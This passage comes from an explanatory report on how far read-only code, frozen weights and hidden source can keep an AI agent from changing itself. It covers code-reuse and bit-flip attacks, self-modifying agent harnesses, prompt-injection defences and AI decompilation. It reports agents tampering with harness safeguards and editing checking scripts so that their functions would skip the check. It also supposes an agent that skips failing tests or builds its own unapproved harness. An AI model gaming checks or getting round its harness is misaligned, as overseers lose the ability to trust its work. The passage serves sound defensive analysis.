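| Read-only image with a hash tree | System files as the machine reads them | Someone with the signing key |
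| Write-protect switch | Everything on the storage chip | Someone at the machine |
| ROM | Code in the chip | Someone who can replace the chip |

Together, these protections can guarantee that the approved code bytes stay unchanged and that no new machine code runs, as long as the hardware works and the program cannot change the permissions or get new code approved.

The guarantee covers only machine code, and many harnesses are written in interpreted languages. If the payroll company's harness is a Python program, the processor runs the Python interpreter and treats the harness as data, so a signature on the interpreter does not protect the harness. The company could put the harness on a virtual disk that the hypervisor makes read-only. Even an agent with root authority in the virtual machine couldn't change the file then, but it could still change the copy in memory. Running the harness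 in a separate virtual machine, as Airlock does with its supervisor, gives stronger protection.

### Fixed code with changeable behaviour

Suppose the payroll software contains a small interpreter in ROM. It keeps a running total and works through a table one row at a time. Each row has one of three operations and a field number from 1 to 4. "Take" copies the field into the total, "multiply" multiplies the total by the field, and "pay" sends the total to the account in the field. For one employee, field 1 is 160 hours, field 2 is an hourly wage of $25, field 3 is the employee's account and field 4 is the manager's account.

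| Row | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 2 |
| 2 | multiply 2 | multiply 2 | multiply 2 |
| 3 | pay 3 | pay 4 | pay 3 |
| Result | $4,000 to the employee | $4,000 to the manager | $625 to the employee |

The interpreter's code is identical in all three cases, so its hash is the same and every signature check passes. Only the data differs, by a single digit. Three operations and four fields allow 12 different rows, so there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible tables of ten rows. Most are nonsense, but with a few more operations and enough memory, a table could express any computation a computer can perform.

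The fixed code still limits what the program can do. This interpreter has no operation for sending an email, so no table can make it send one. If the code for "pay" rejected every account except the one in field 3, no table could redirect the money. Read-only protection is therefore most valuable for a small program that checks requests, such as a reference monitor. It does much less for a Python interpreter or a command shell, which does whatever its input describes, or for the code that runs a neural network, where weights and prompts are also data.

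### Approved code in an unintended order

Those limits assume that the interpreter runs as its author wrote it. An attacker who can divert a program from its normal course can run parts of its existing code in an order nobody intended. W⊕X does not prevent this technique, called code reuse, because every instruction comes from an approved, unchanged page.

Before 2007, engineers knew that attackers could call a program's existing functions one after another, but they considered this a limited threat. They thought such an attack could not branch or loop, and that removing dangerous functions would restrict it further. Shacham showed that neither limit holds. An attacker could perform any computation without calling a single function, using fragments of two or three instructions from the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. In terms of the payroll example, the attacker's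 data is the table and the fragments are the operations of an unintended interpreter.

Many of the fragments appeared only when the processor started reading partway through an instruction that the compiler had produced. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, which Shacham compares to English without spaces or punctuation. In such text, a reader who starts at the second letter of "the address" finds the word "head". Other processors avoid this ambiguity by using instructions of fixed length, but a later paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, extended the result to a second, very different type of processor.

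The clearest test of read-only code involved the Sequoia AVC Advantage, a voting machine designed in the early 1980s. Its software was entirely in ROM, and a circuit prevented the processor from running anything in writable memory. On Linux or Windows, a system call can change which memory is executable, but no software could do so on this machine. *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?* describes how Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues nevertheless made the machine behave however they chose, including moving votes from one candidate to another, by inserting a prepared memory cartridge. They built the attack from fragments of the machine's own code and data, and sixteen kilobytes contained enough of them.

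The read-only guarantee held throughout, since the approved bytes never changed and no new machine code ran. But security also depended on the approved code handling every cartridge correctly, and it did not. The team had no source code. Their work took less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that someone else could repeat it for about $100,000. This form of code reuse became public some two decades after the machine was designed, so the designers could hardly have included it in their threat model.

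ROM did make recovery easy. Checkoway told Science Codex (*Computer scientists*) that restarting the machine from ROM removes the attack and restores the original behaviour. But the machine must really restart, and the attack could fake this by making it appear to switch off and on again. The payroll company can get a similar benefit by starting each session from a read-only image, provided it doesn't then reload the data that caused the problem, which could include notes a coding agent carried over from an earlier session.

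### Changed data and newly written code

An attacker may need to change only a program's data, which engineers call a data-only attack. Suppose a program records in memory whether the current user is an administrator. If a flaw lets an attacker change that value, the program will still run its approved code in the intended order, but it will grant the attacker an administrator's powers.

Some programs also have good reasons to create machine code while they run. Web browsers, for example, translate the scripts in web pages into machine code to run them faster. Forbidding all new machine code would slow browsers down, so operating systems that restrict it usually make an exception for them. Each exception adds the browser's translator to the trusted computing base.

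For the payroll agent, the exception covers most of the job, because the agent has to compile and run the code it edits. The company could require a signature on every build, but a service that signed builds automatically would approve whatever the agent wrote, and having a person review each one would halt the work. Signing would also miss test scripts, which the Python interpreter runs without any new machine code. The realistic policy is to let new code run in the agent's workspace and keep the harness, the monitoring tools and everything outside the virtual machine read-only.

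### Checking where a program goes next

Control-flow integrity is the main defense against code reuse. Programs often store the address of the function they will call next in writable memory, where an attacker may be able to change it. A compiler can work out which functions each such call can legitimately reach and insert a check just before the call. If the address does not belong to one of those functions, the program crashes. The checks depend on W⊕X, because an attacker who could write to the code could remove them.

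The lists are longer than they should be. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, groups functions by the types of their inputs and outputs, so a call may go to any function of the matching type, including one it shouldn't reach. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, tested LLVM's checks against four real flaws from the classes attackers exploit most. The checks blocked two of the attacks and only partly restricted or failed to stop the other two.

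Hardware support for such checks can take up little chip area but may still slow programs down. *CVA6-CFI* (2026), which added this support to a processor based on the open RISC-V design, reports a 1.0% larger chip and a slowdown of up to 15.6% on a set of automotive programs.

Many systems lack these checks. In *SoK*, Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024) examined more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images and found that, depending on the type of check, up to 94% of programs had no protection. Every program they analysed relied on at least one unprotected library, which gave attackers unchecked code to use. On Windows, only 2.63% of files lacked protection, but the standard Windows scheme puts all legitimate destinations in one group, so it rules out much less. In *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel (2024) found the checks in fewer than 1% of programs in Ubuntu and Debian, two versions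 of Linux that the payroll agent's virtual machine might well run.

Shadow stacks protect a different set of addresses, the ones a program returns to when a function finishes. The program saves these addresses in writable memory. With a shadow stack, the processor keeps a second copy where ordinary instructions can't write, and stops the program if the two copies differ. Shanbhogue and colleagues (2019), in *Security analysis of processor instruction set architecture for enforcing control-flow integrity*, modelled Intel's version and found that processors completed about 1.65% fewer instructions per cycle on average, and 2.71% fewer for the worst-affected group of programs. They measured no perceptible slowdown from a companion feature that lets indirect calls and jumps land only on marked instructions. However, any indirect call or jump can land on any marked instruction, so this feature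 is as coarse as the Windows scheme.

Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced in its chips in 2018, attaches a short code to a stored address. The processor computes the code from the address and a secret key, and checks it before using the address. Apple says the feature makes attacks much more complex, but does not quantify the improvement. It also acknowledges that timing differences in the first version could have let an attacker identify a valid code.

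All of these checks target the order in which code runs, so data-only attacks remain possible. Becker and colleagues note that most control-flow schemes assume an adversary model that excludes such attacks.

### Removing the memory errors themselves

Code-reuse attacks and many data-only attacks start from a memory error, such as a program writing past the end of the space it has reserved. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors through compiler-enforced rules and checks made while the program runs. Preventing the error protects data as well as control flow, because the attacker never gets the first unauthorised write.

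The evidence from Android is strong. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before release, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even if that result was lucky and five or six cases would be typical, the difference would still be nearly a thousandfold. Some of the difference may exist because people have had decades to find flaws in the older code.

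Rust also seems to have saved Google time. Google reversed medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. The main burden is rewriting existing code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations the compiler cannot check. A memory-safe interpreter would also run Table B just as it runs Table A.

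For older code, Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement has the processor check memory accesses. The system gives each small piece of memory a secret tag, and an access succeeds only if it carries the matching tag. Apple's own attack team could not rebuild any of the real attacks it took from previous years to work against the new protection.

Apple announced this in September 2025. By May 2026, outside researchers had an attack that worked on a Mac with the protection switched on. Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) describes it as a data-only attack, in which the program still ran as designed. According to *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), an AI model, Mythos Preview, helped the researchers find the flaws and develop the attack. Apple had promised only that such attacks would become much more expensive, not that they would be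 impossible. That kind of promise is harder to rely on when AI makes flaws easier to find.

### When protected memory changes by itself

Every protection described so far assumes that memory keeps what the computer stored in it. Ordinary memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. Very frequent access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Page permissions do not prevent this, because the program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, and no instruction writes to the protected page.

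Researchers first produced such flips in graphics processors (GPUs) in 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flips across four banks of memory on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, and none on the other two models tested. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports far more, between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models.

Nvidia recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence. On these cards it appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. It can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may wrongly correct the block without reporting an error.

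Error correction works well only when bit flips are rare. If *n* flips land at random among *M* blocks, about *n*²/(2*M*) blocks will contain two flips, which the memory can't correct. Doubling the number of flips therefore roughly quadruples the number of uncorrectable errors. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the chance of getting one such block was about one in a million. On the most vulnerable card that Lin and colleagues tested, about 94,000 flips among 16.8 million blocks should give roughly 265 blocks with two flips. They found 306, along with two blocks that had three.

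Lin and colleagues then switched error correction on. The A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one put the card out of use until someone reset it. The researchers also showed that an attacker could still gain unauthorised privileges, partly because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. The attack broke the assumption that detecting a corrupted value would stop programs from using it.

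An attacker needs to run programs on the GPU to do any of this. The payroll agent can't, because it only exchanges text with the accelerator servers, but an agent that writes GPU programs for AI research can. It is unclear how far the results extend to data centres. Nvidia's A100, the only data-centre chip in the 2025 tests, uses a different type of memory and showed no bit flips, and Lin and colleagues tested only workstation models.

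## What read-only protection leaves changeable in a learned model

Read-only protection suggests a simple argument that an AI cannot change itself. It has two premises:

1. An AI can change itself only by editing its code.
2. Its code is read-only, so the AI cannot edit it.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false for neural networks. Page permissions, signed code and read-only chips can make the second premise true.

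### Where a neural network's behaviour comes from

The code that runs a neural network multiplies and adds numbers. It contains no rules about payroll, Python or how to tell a good repair from a bad one. An operator can run models from several developers on the same software by loading different weights, much as the fixed payroll interpreter ran different tables.

A network with a single unit is enough to show this. Suppose a program decides whether to pay an overtime claim at once or send it to a manager. It takes two inputs, the strength of the evidence (x₁) and the number of past errors (x₂), and computes

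score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The program pays a claim if its score, the weighted sum of the inputs x₁ and x₂, is positive. For a claim with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the weights 1 and −2 give a score of 1, so the program pays. Changing the weights to 1 and −4 gives a score of −1, so the claim goes to the manager, although the code is identical. A different input can also change the decision. With the first pair of weights, a second past error raises x₂ to 2 and lowers the score from 1 to −1.

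A language model works the same way on a much larger scale. It computes p = f(θ, c), where f is the arithmetic, θ is the weights, c is the context (all the text the model receives) and p is the probability of each possible next token. Making the code read-only fixes f, but θ and c can still change.

New input can change what an AI does without changing its code. If "the AI itself" means the code, the argument that input leaves the AI itself unchanged is true by definition. But the payroll company then can't use that argument to tell whether the agent will behave tomorrow as it did in yesterday's tests, which is what the company wanted to know.

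### What frozen and attested weights guarantee

Running a model only reads its weights. Changing them requires training software and permission to write to the stored copy, so an operator can freeze the weights by withholding both. The same context then gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences when accelerators add numbers in a different order. The text can still vary, because the harness or the server usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities.

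*SIA* (2026) describes a system that edits an agent's harness until the gains level off and then updates the model's weights as well. Freezing the weights makes the second step impossible.

Engineers detect substituted weights by hashing them, as they do with code, because changing even one weight changes the hash. *Sentry* (2025) computes the hashes on the GPU, where the model runs, and can hash each layer separately before combining the results. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), protected hardware hashes the weights once at start-up and signs the result together with a fresh number from whoever is checking, so nobody can reuse an old report.

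A hash covers only the data used to compute it. Besides weights, a model file may contain a graph, which lists the operations to perform and their order. *ShadowLogic* (2025) shows that someone can hide a back door in the graph without changing any weights, and recommends signing the graph too. A hash also does not show how the weights were produced. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks cover the finished model but not the tools that built it, any of which an attacker could have compromised.

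Checking is harder for a customer who doesn't trust the provider's hardware. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reviews the options. Generating a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a reply took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models of the Llama 2 generation. At 200 seconds per token, proving a 500-token reply would take more than a day. Running the same model again on a trusted machine and comparing the results takes much less computation. One such method could detect almost perfectly, from 300 tokens, whether a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model. But whoever does the checking needs their own copy of the weights, which few companies give to customers.

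### Bit flips in stored weights

Memory faults can change weights after the start-up check, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

*SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen bit flip can badly degrade a language model. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, generate text endlessly. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), other researchers have used several flips in GPU memory to undo a model's safety training.

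Some of this evidence, including the collapse of a language model after one flip in its weights, comes from simulations that assume the attacker can flip any bit they choose. In real memory, an attacker can flip only the bits that happen to be weak. The attack on safety training did use real GPU memory. Random flips are far more likely to damage a model than to improve it, so they matter as faults or as attacks by outsiders, not as a way for an AI to improve itself.

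Error-correcting memory repairs isolated bit flips. An operator can also recompute the hash of the weights while the model runs and reload them from a read-only copy if the hash has changed. With a check every ten minutes, a corrupted weight stays in use for about ten minutes at most, but each check must reread all the weights. These checks would also miss errors in the cached context, which servers keep to avoid processing the same text twice. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* simulates single bit flips in this cache and proposes a separate integrity check.

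### What still changes when code and weights are fixed

Suppose on Monday the payroll agent finds some overtime tests failing, decides they are out of date and saves a note to skip them. On Tuesday the harness adds the note to the context, and the agent skips the tests. The weights have the same hash on both days, but the agent's behaviour has changed, and the change will last until someone deletes the note.

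The context leaves a lot of room for such changes. If each token carries up to 16 bits, a context of 100,000 tokens can hold up to 1.6 million bits of facts and instructions. Agent developers rely on this capacity. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes how they have moved abilities out of the weights and into stored memory, reusable skills and the harness. It attributes many of the largest gains in reliability to these changes rather than to better models.

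| What can change | Effect on the payroll agent | Cost of making it read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each message or test result affects the next step | The agent cannot take in a request |
| Stored memory and notes | A conclusion from one session guides later ones | Every session starts from the same point |
| Skills (saved instructions for a type of task) | The agent follows a procedure that it or someone else wrote earlier | A person has to approve each new skill |
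| Retrieved documents | A revised manual changes the agent's plan | The documents go out of date |
| Scripts the agent writes | New code does things for which the harness has no tool | The agent cannot repair software |
| Other models it calls | A provider may replace the model behind a familiar name | The company has to fix a version and check it |

An agent that can run scripts and call the model can bypass a read-only harness. The payroll agent's virtual machine can reach the accelerator servers, so the agent could write a short program that sends its own prompts there and acts on the replies. That program would be a second, unapproved harness. Moving the approved harness to a separate virtual machine, as Airlock does with its supervisor, prevents this only if the company keeps the model's access key there too.

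### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Several experiments have measured how far an agent can improve while its weights stay frozen. They draw on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system began with one coding agent, built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent's model analysed logs of the agent's past attempts and proposed a new feature, which the agent then added to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive.

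The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing files by line, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the edits, so self-modification mattered. The final harness also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the run, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The improvement was therefore in the harness, and checking a hash of the weights would not detect it.

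The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable as well. This brought no clear advantage in coding but helped elsewhere. When agents had to predict which research papers a conference had accepted, the median score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.71, but it stayed at 0 when the procedure was locked. The gain looks larger than it was because the first agent scored 0 only for failing to give its answers in the required format. The models and tests stayed fixed throughout, and the experiments do not show that such improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

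In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with another agent's. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, this worked much better than editing after one failure at a time. Part of the gain was specific to those tasks. The same harness raised the score only from 16.7% to 26.7% on a harder benchmark that the system had not used.

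The pattern holds across several models. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so a company might have no separate period of self-modification to supervise.

Some of the scores may be too high. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) flagged edits that compromised measurements, records or other safeguards in all five systems they audited, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. But the gains on other benchmarks and with other models suggest that much of the improvement is real.

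Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, froze a small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had larger models edit its harness to test which kinds of edit work. When the larger models could only add written rules, their first rule was that the agent must not finish with an empty or untested change. On tasks from an unfamiliar project, the share of runs in which the agent finished without checking for this rose from 15% to 30%. With only 20 such tasks, the rise from three runs to six could be chance, but the rule did not stop the behaviour. When the larger models could edit the code, they added a check that blocked the exit, and the share fell to zero.

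| System | What it could edit | Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and workflow | Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for proposing edits | Full Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
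| Shah and Kathrotia | One part of the harness at a time | SWE-bench Lite, 40 unseen tasks | 5.0% | 40.0% |

The starting scores differ because the models and initial harnesses differ, so the table does not rank the methods.

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. They would also forbid a modified harness from giving itself more access than its predecessor had. Ordinary software can check that rule by comparing two lists of permissions, without judging the quality of the new code. Liu and colleagues followed a similar principle by running their agents in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files.

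### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A processor can enforce the rule against memory that is both writable and executable because every memory page has permission bits. Language models have no equivalent. The user's request, the agent's notes and a web page written by a stranger all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which the same arithmetic processes. Special tokens may mark where the request ends and the web page begins, but only training makes the model treat the two differently.

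A model separates instructions from data if it obeys a sentence in its instructions but not the same sentence in a document it has to summarise. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a way to measure this and found that none of nine leading models had a dedicated mechanism for it. Better prompts and extra training did not produce a model that both separated the two reliably and remained useful.

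*ASIDE* (2025) marks data inside the model itself. Each token enters a network as a vector, a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the vectors of tokens that come from data. In two dimensions, a quarter turn changes (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which has the same length but a different direction. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so the writer of a web page cannot make its text enter the model as an instruction. Models with this change were better at separating instructions from data, even without special safety training, and developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the original training.

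ASIDE separates instructions from data less strictly than the processor does, because a model that can distinguish data tokens may still follow instructions in them. The support for ASIDE is therefore graded "tested".

Engineers can enforce a stricter separation outside the model. In one design, the first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and can only fill in values the plan requires, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary code carries out the plan. Hostile text can supply a false value but cannot add a step, provided the code never treats a value as a command.

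This design suits tasks whose steps someone can plan in advance. An agent repairing payroll software can't work that way, because it has to read the error messages before it knows what to do next. It also has good reason to follow some instructions in the files it reads, such as the programmers' note on how to run the tests. An absolute ban would stop much of its work, just as forbidding all new machine code would slow web browsers.

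Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent an equivalent of the data-only attack. If a document gives the wrong overtime rate, an agent that follows only the company's instructions can still write software that underpays people.

### The authorised route to a new version

Read-only protection blocks unauthorised changes, but developers still need a way to release new versions, and AI systems now do much of the development work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution or disclose how much of this code went into use without human changes.

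Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing a day's code took ten minutes in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much with the same care would take seven and a half hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. An automated Claude reviewer already reads each proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, because the checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, but most of the bugs would still have got through.

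A model is also not an independent check on code that the same model wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses 10% of other programmers' flaws but 50% of its own, because whatever led it to make a mistake also makes the mistake hard for it to see. It would then miss 500 of 1,000 flaws in its own code, instead of the 100 it would miss in someone else's.

AI also helps produce the next set of weights. Claude generates and processes training data and automates evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A model with frozen weights can therefore influence its successor's weights without write access to any weights. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that using AI to build new models could pose a considerable safety risk.

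CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. The figures do not show how many harmful actions got through. Such screening is also better suited to stopping actions that do immediate harm than to catching flaws in code that may matter only months later.

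Signing a new version adds little protection if an automated service signs whatever passes the tests and agents can edit the tests. A developer can avoid this by keeping the signing key away from every machine that agents use and requiring a person to approve any change to the tests, the permissions or the review system. The developer should also record which code and data produced each set of weights, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that efficient ways to cryptographically tie training data to the finished model are still lacking.

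The payroll company needs a smaller version of these rules. It can accept routine repairs that pass automated tests the agent cannot edit, and have a person read any patch that changes the tests, the harness or the code that decides which account receives the money.

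## Compiled programs and hidden source code

Read-only protection stops a program from changing its code but usually lets it read that code. A developer can also keep the source code off the machine, leaving only the compiled program. The argument for doing this with an AI system is that it cannot work out how it is built from its compiled form alone, so it cannot alter itself.

### What compilation removes

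Suppose the payroll software counts every hour above 40 twice. In the programming language C, that rule might look like this:

```c
/* Hours above 40 count double. */
int paid_hours(int hours) {
    int overtime = hours - 40;
    if (overtime > 0)
        hours = hours + overtime;
    return hours;
}
```

A compiler can translate this into five instructions for an Intel or AMD processor, taking up 12 bytes. In the table, `edi` and `eax` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor.

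| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 89 F8 | `mov eax, edi` | Copy the hours into the result |
| 83 FF 28 | `cmp edi, 40` | Compare the hours with 40 |
| 7E 04 | `jle +4` | If they are 40 or fewer, skip the next four bytes |
| 8D 44 3F D8 | `lea eax, [rdi+rdi-40]` | Set the result to twice the hours minus 40 |
| C3 | `ret` | Return the result |

The comment and the variable names are gone, and developers usually strip out the function's name too. The compiler also merged the subtraction and the addition into one step, so nothing in the compiled program corresponds to `overtime`. The source code `2 * hours - 40` could have produced the same 12 bytes, so no one can tell from the bytes alone which version the programmer wrote.

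Everything the processor needs is still there, including the comparison, the arithmetic and the number 40, which is 28 in hexadecimal. A decompiler, a tool that translates machine code back into something like C, might produce this:

```c
int FUN_00101129(int param_1) {
    if (40 < param_1)
        param_1 = param_1 * 2 - 40;
    return param_1;
}
```

Quesma, whose benchmark has AI agents look for back doors in compiled programs, points out that such names mean nothing. But the logic is correct, so a reader who knows that the program calculates wages can guess what the 40 is for, and language models are good at this kind of guess.

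### Secrecy and write protection

Keeping a compiled system's source code secret does not write-protect the system, so it may still be able to alter itself. Lowering the overtime threshold to 35 hours requires changing only two of the 12 bytes, 28 to 23 and D8 to DD. That takes permission to write to the file, not the source code. If the company withholds that permission, even an agent with the complete source can't make the change.

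Hiding the source code does even less to stop an AI from understanding itself, because most of its behaviour comes from its weights and the harness has to describe its tools to the model anyway.

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on secrecy of this kind. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Saltzer and Schroeder later included open design among their principles for computer security. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, much faster than it could redesign a program that thousands of people use.

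Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the payroll company can test its protections by assuming that the agent has read all of the harness's source code. A sandbox or a signature check should still work just as well, but a protection that depends on the agent having only the binary would fail.

### How much source code AI can recover

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* explains their strictest standard, matching decompilation, in which the new C code must compile to the same bytes as the original game.

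Decompilation used to take years. A team needed six years or more to finish decompiling *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 game whose main program is only 3.88 megabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled after over six years*. OpenAI's Astra model helped with the last part. In late 2025, Lewis estimated in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that Claude Opus 4.5 could match about 79% of the functions in another game.

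Progress in 2026 was much faster. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* reports that AI agents rebuilt a 2004 test version of *Resident Evil 4* in under seven days, producing more than 523,000 lines of code that compile to the same bytes as the original. The agents had a surviving file of the original function names, which is an unusual advantage. They also needed 782 special markers in the code to make the compiled output match.

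Maurice Heumann's AI agents spent three months rebuilding the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that the rebuilt version now contains 99% of the game's functions, and that 83% match the original byte for byte. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, and said the same usage would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at the per-token prices developers pay.

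The same methods work on commercial software. Without the source code, researchers at the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild Slack, a workplace messaging program, well enough to add a text autocomplete feature, according to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). Their copy of Apple's Finder still has gaps, but when they rebuilt a piece of malware, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions to functions in the copy.

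In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked progress on these game projects, closed its public index and leaderboard and stopped accepting new projects. GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that people were using AI to finish other teams' projects against those teams' wishes and racing to release poor PC versions. Existing projects keep their pages, and Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* adds that the site has no set shutdown date. The site's creator, Luke Street, accepts that AI speeds up the work considerably when people guide it. He warns that unguided models can produce code that compiles to the right bytes but would not pass for the original developers' work.

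Some companies already act as though compiling a program does little to keep its workings secret. The game studio Digital Sun postponed a public test of an unfinished game because it feared someone would use AI to copy the game and sell the copy first, according to VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026).

Research benchmarks give lower scores. *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?* (Kohli et al., 2026) tested eight recovery methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without the original names. The table shows four of the methods.

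| Method | Compiles and fits the original interface | Passes behaviour tests | Matches byte for byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 3% |

These scores are better read as a lower bound on what AI can do. The methods that work with any model, including Agent4Decompile, ran on an open model with 31 billion weights, which is far less capable than the models used in the game projects. Stripping out the names mainly made the recovered code harder to read. Heavy compiler optimisation and source languages other than C reduced decompilation performance.

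### Why an automatic check makes the task manageable

In their first month, Heumann's agents produced code that was very readable but wrong, with some logic invented and some missing. A reviewing agent did not stop this, partly because it had no objective standard and partly because it believed the other agents' comments justifying their changes.

Heumann then obtained the compiler that had built the original game and wrote a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte, and reported a pass or a fail. With that feedback, even cheaper models that had previously produced very poor code became useful.

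The check helps so much because the model can retry each function until an attempt passes. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a function right on each independent attempt, 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success, and the check identifies which attempt succeeded. Without a check, a model that gets each function right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of 1,000 functions right, and nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

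The check itself needs protection. Heumann's agents inserted machine instructions directly into the source and repeatedly tried to edit the checking script so that it would skip their functions. Heumann banned inserted machine instructions, and the build system now compares the script's hash with a stored copy.

Ordinary tests are a weaker check because they cover only some inputs. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) generated many more test inputs for functions recovered by AI decompilers and conventional tools. Of the 12,133 results that had passed all the supplied tests, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input.

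One example divides an image into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. None of the ten supplied tests covered the last band. An AI rewrite that confused the two widths passed all ten, but matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. The unedited output of two conventional decompilers was uglier but matched the original on all 100.

Copies may contain more errors when nobody can compare them with an original in this way. Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* describes a Photoshop replacement that a developer built with Claude after reverse-engineering Adobe's programs. The replacement does most of what the reviewer needed, but users report that it sometimes deletes images.

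### Obfuscation

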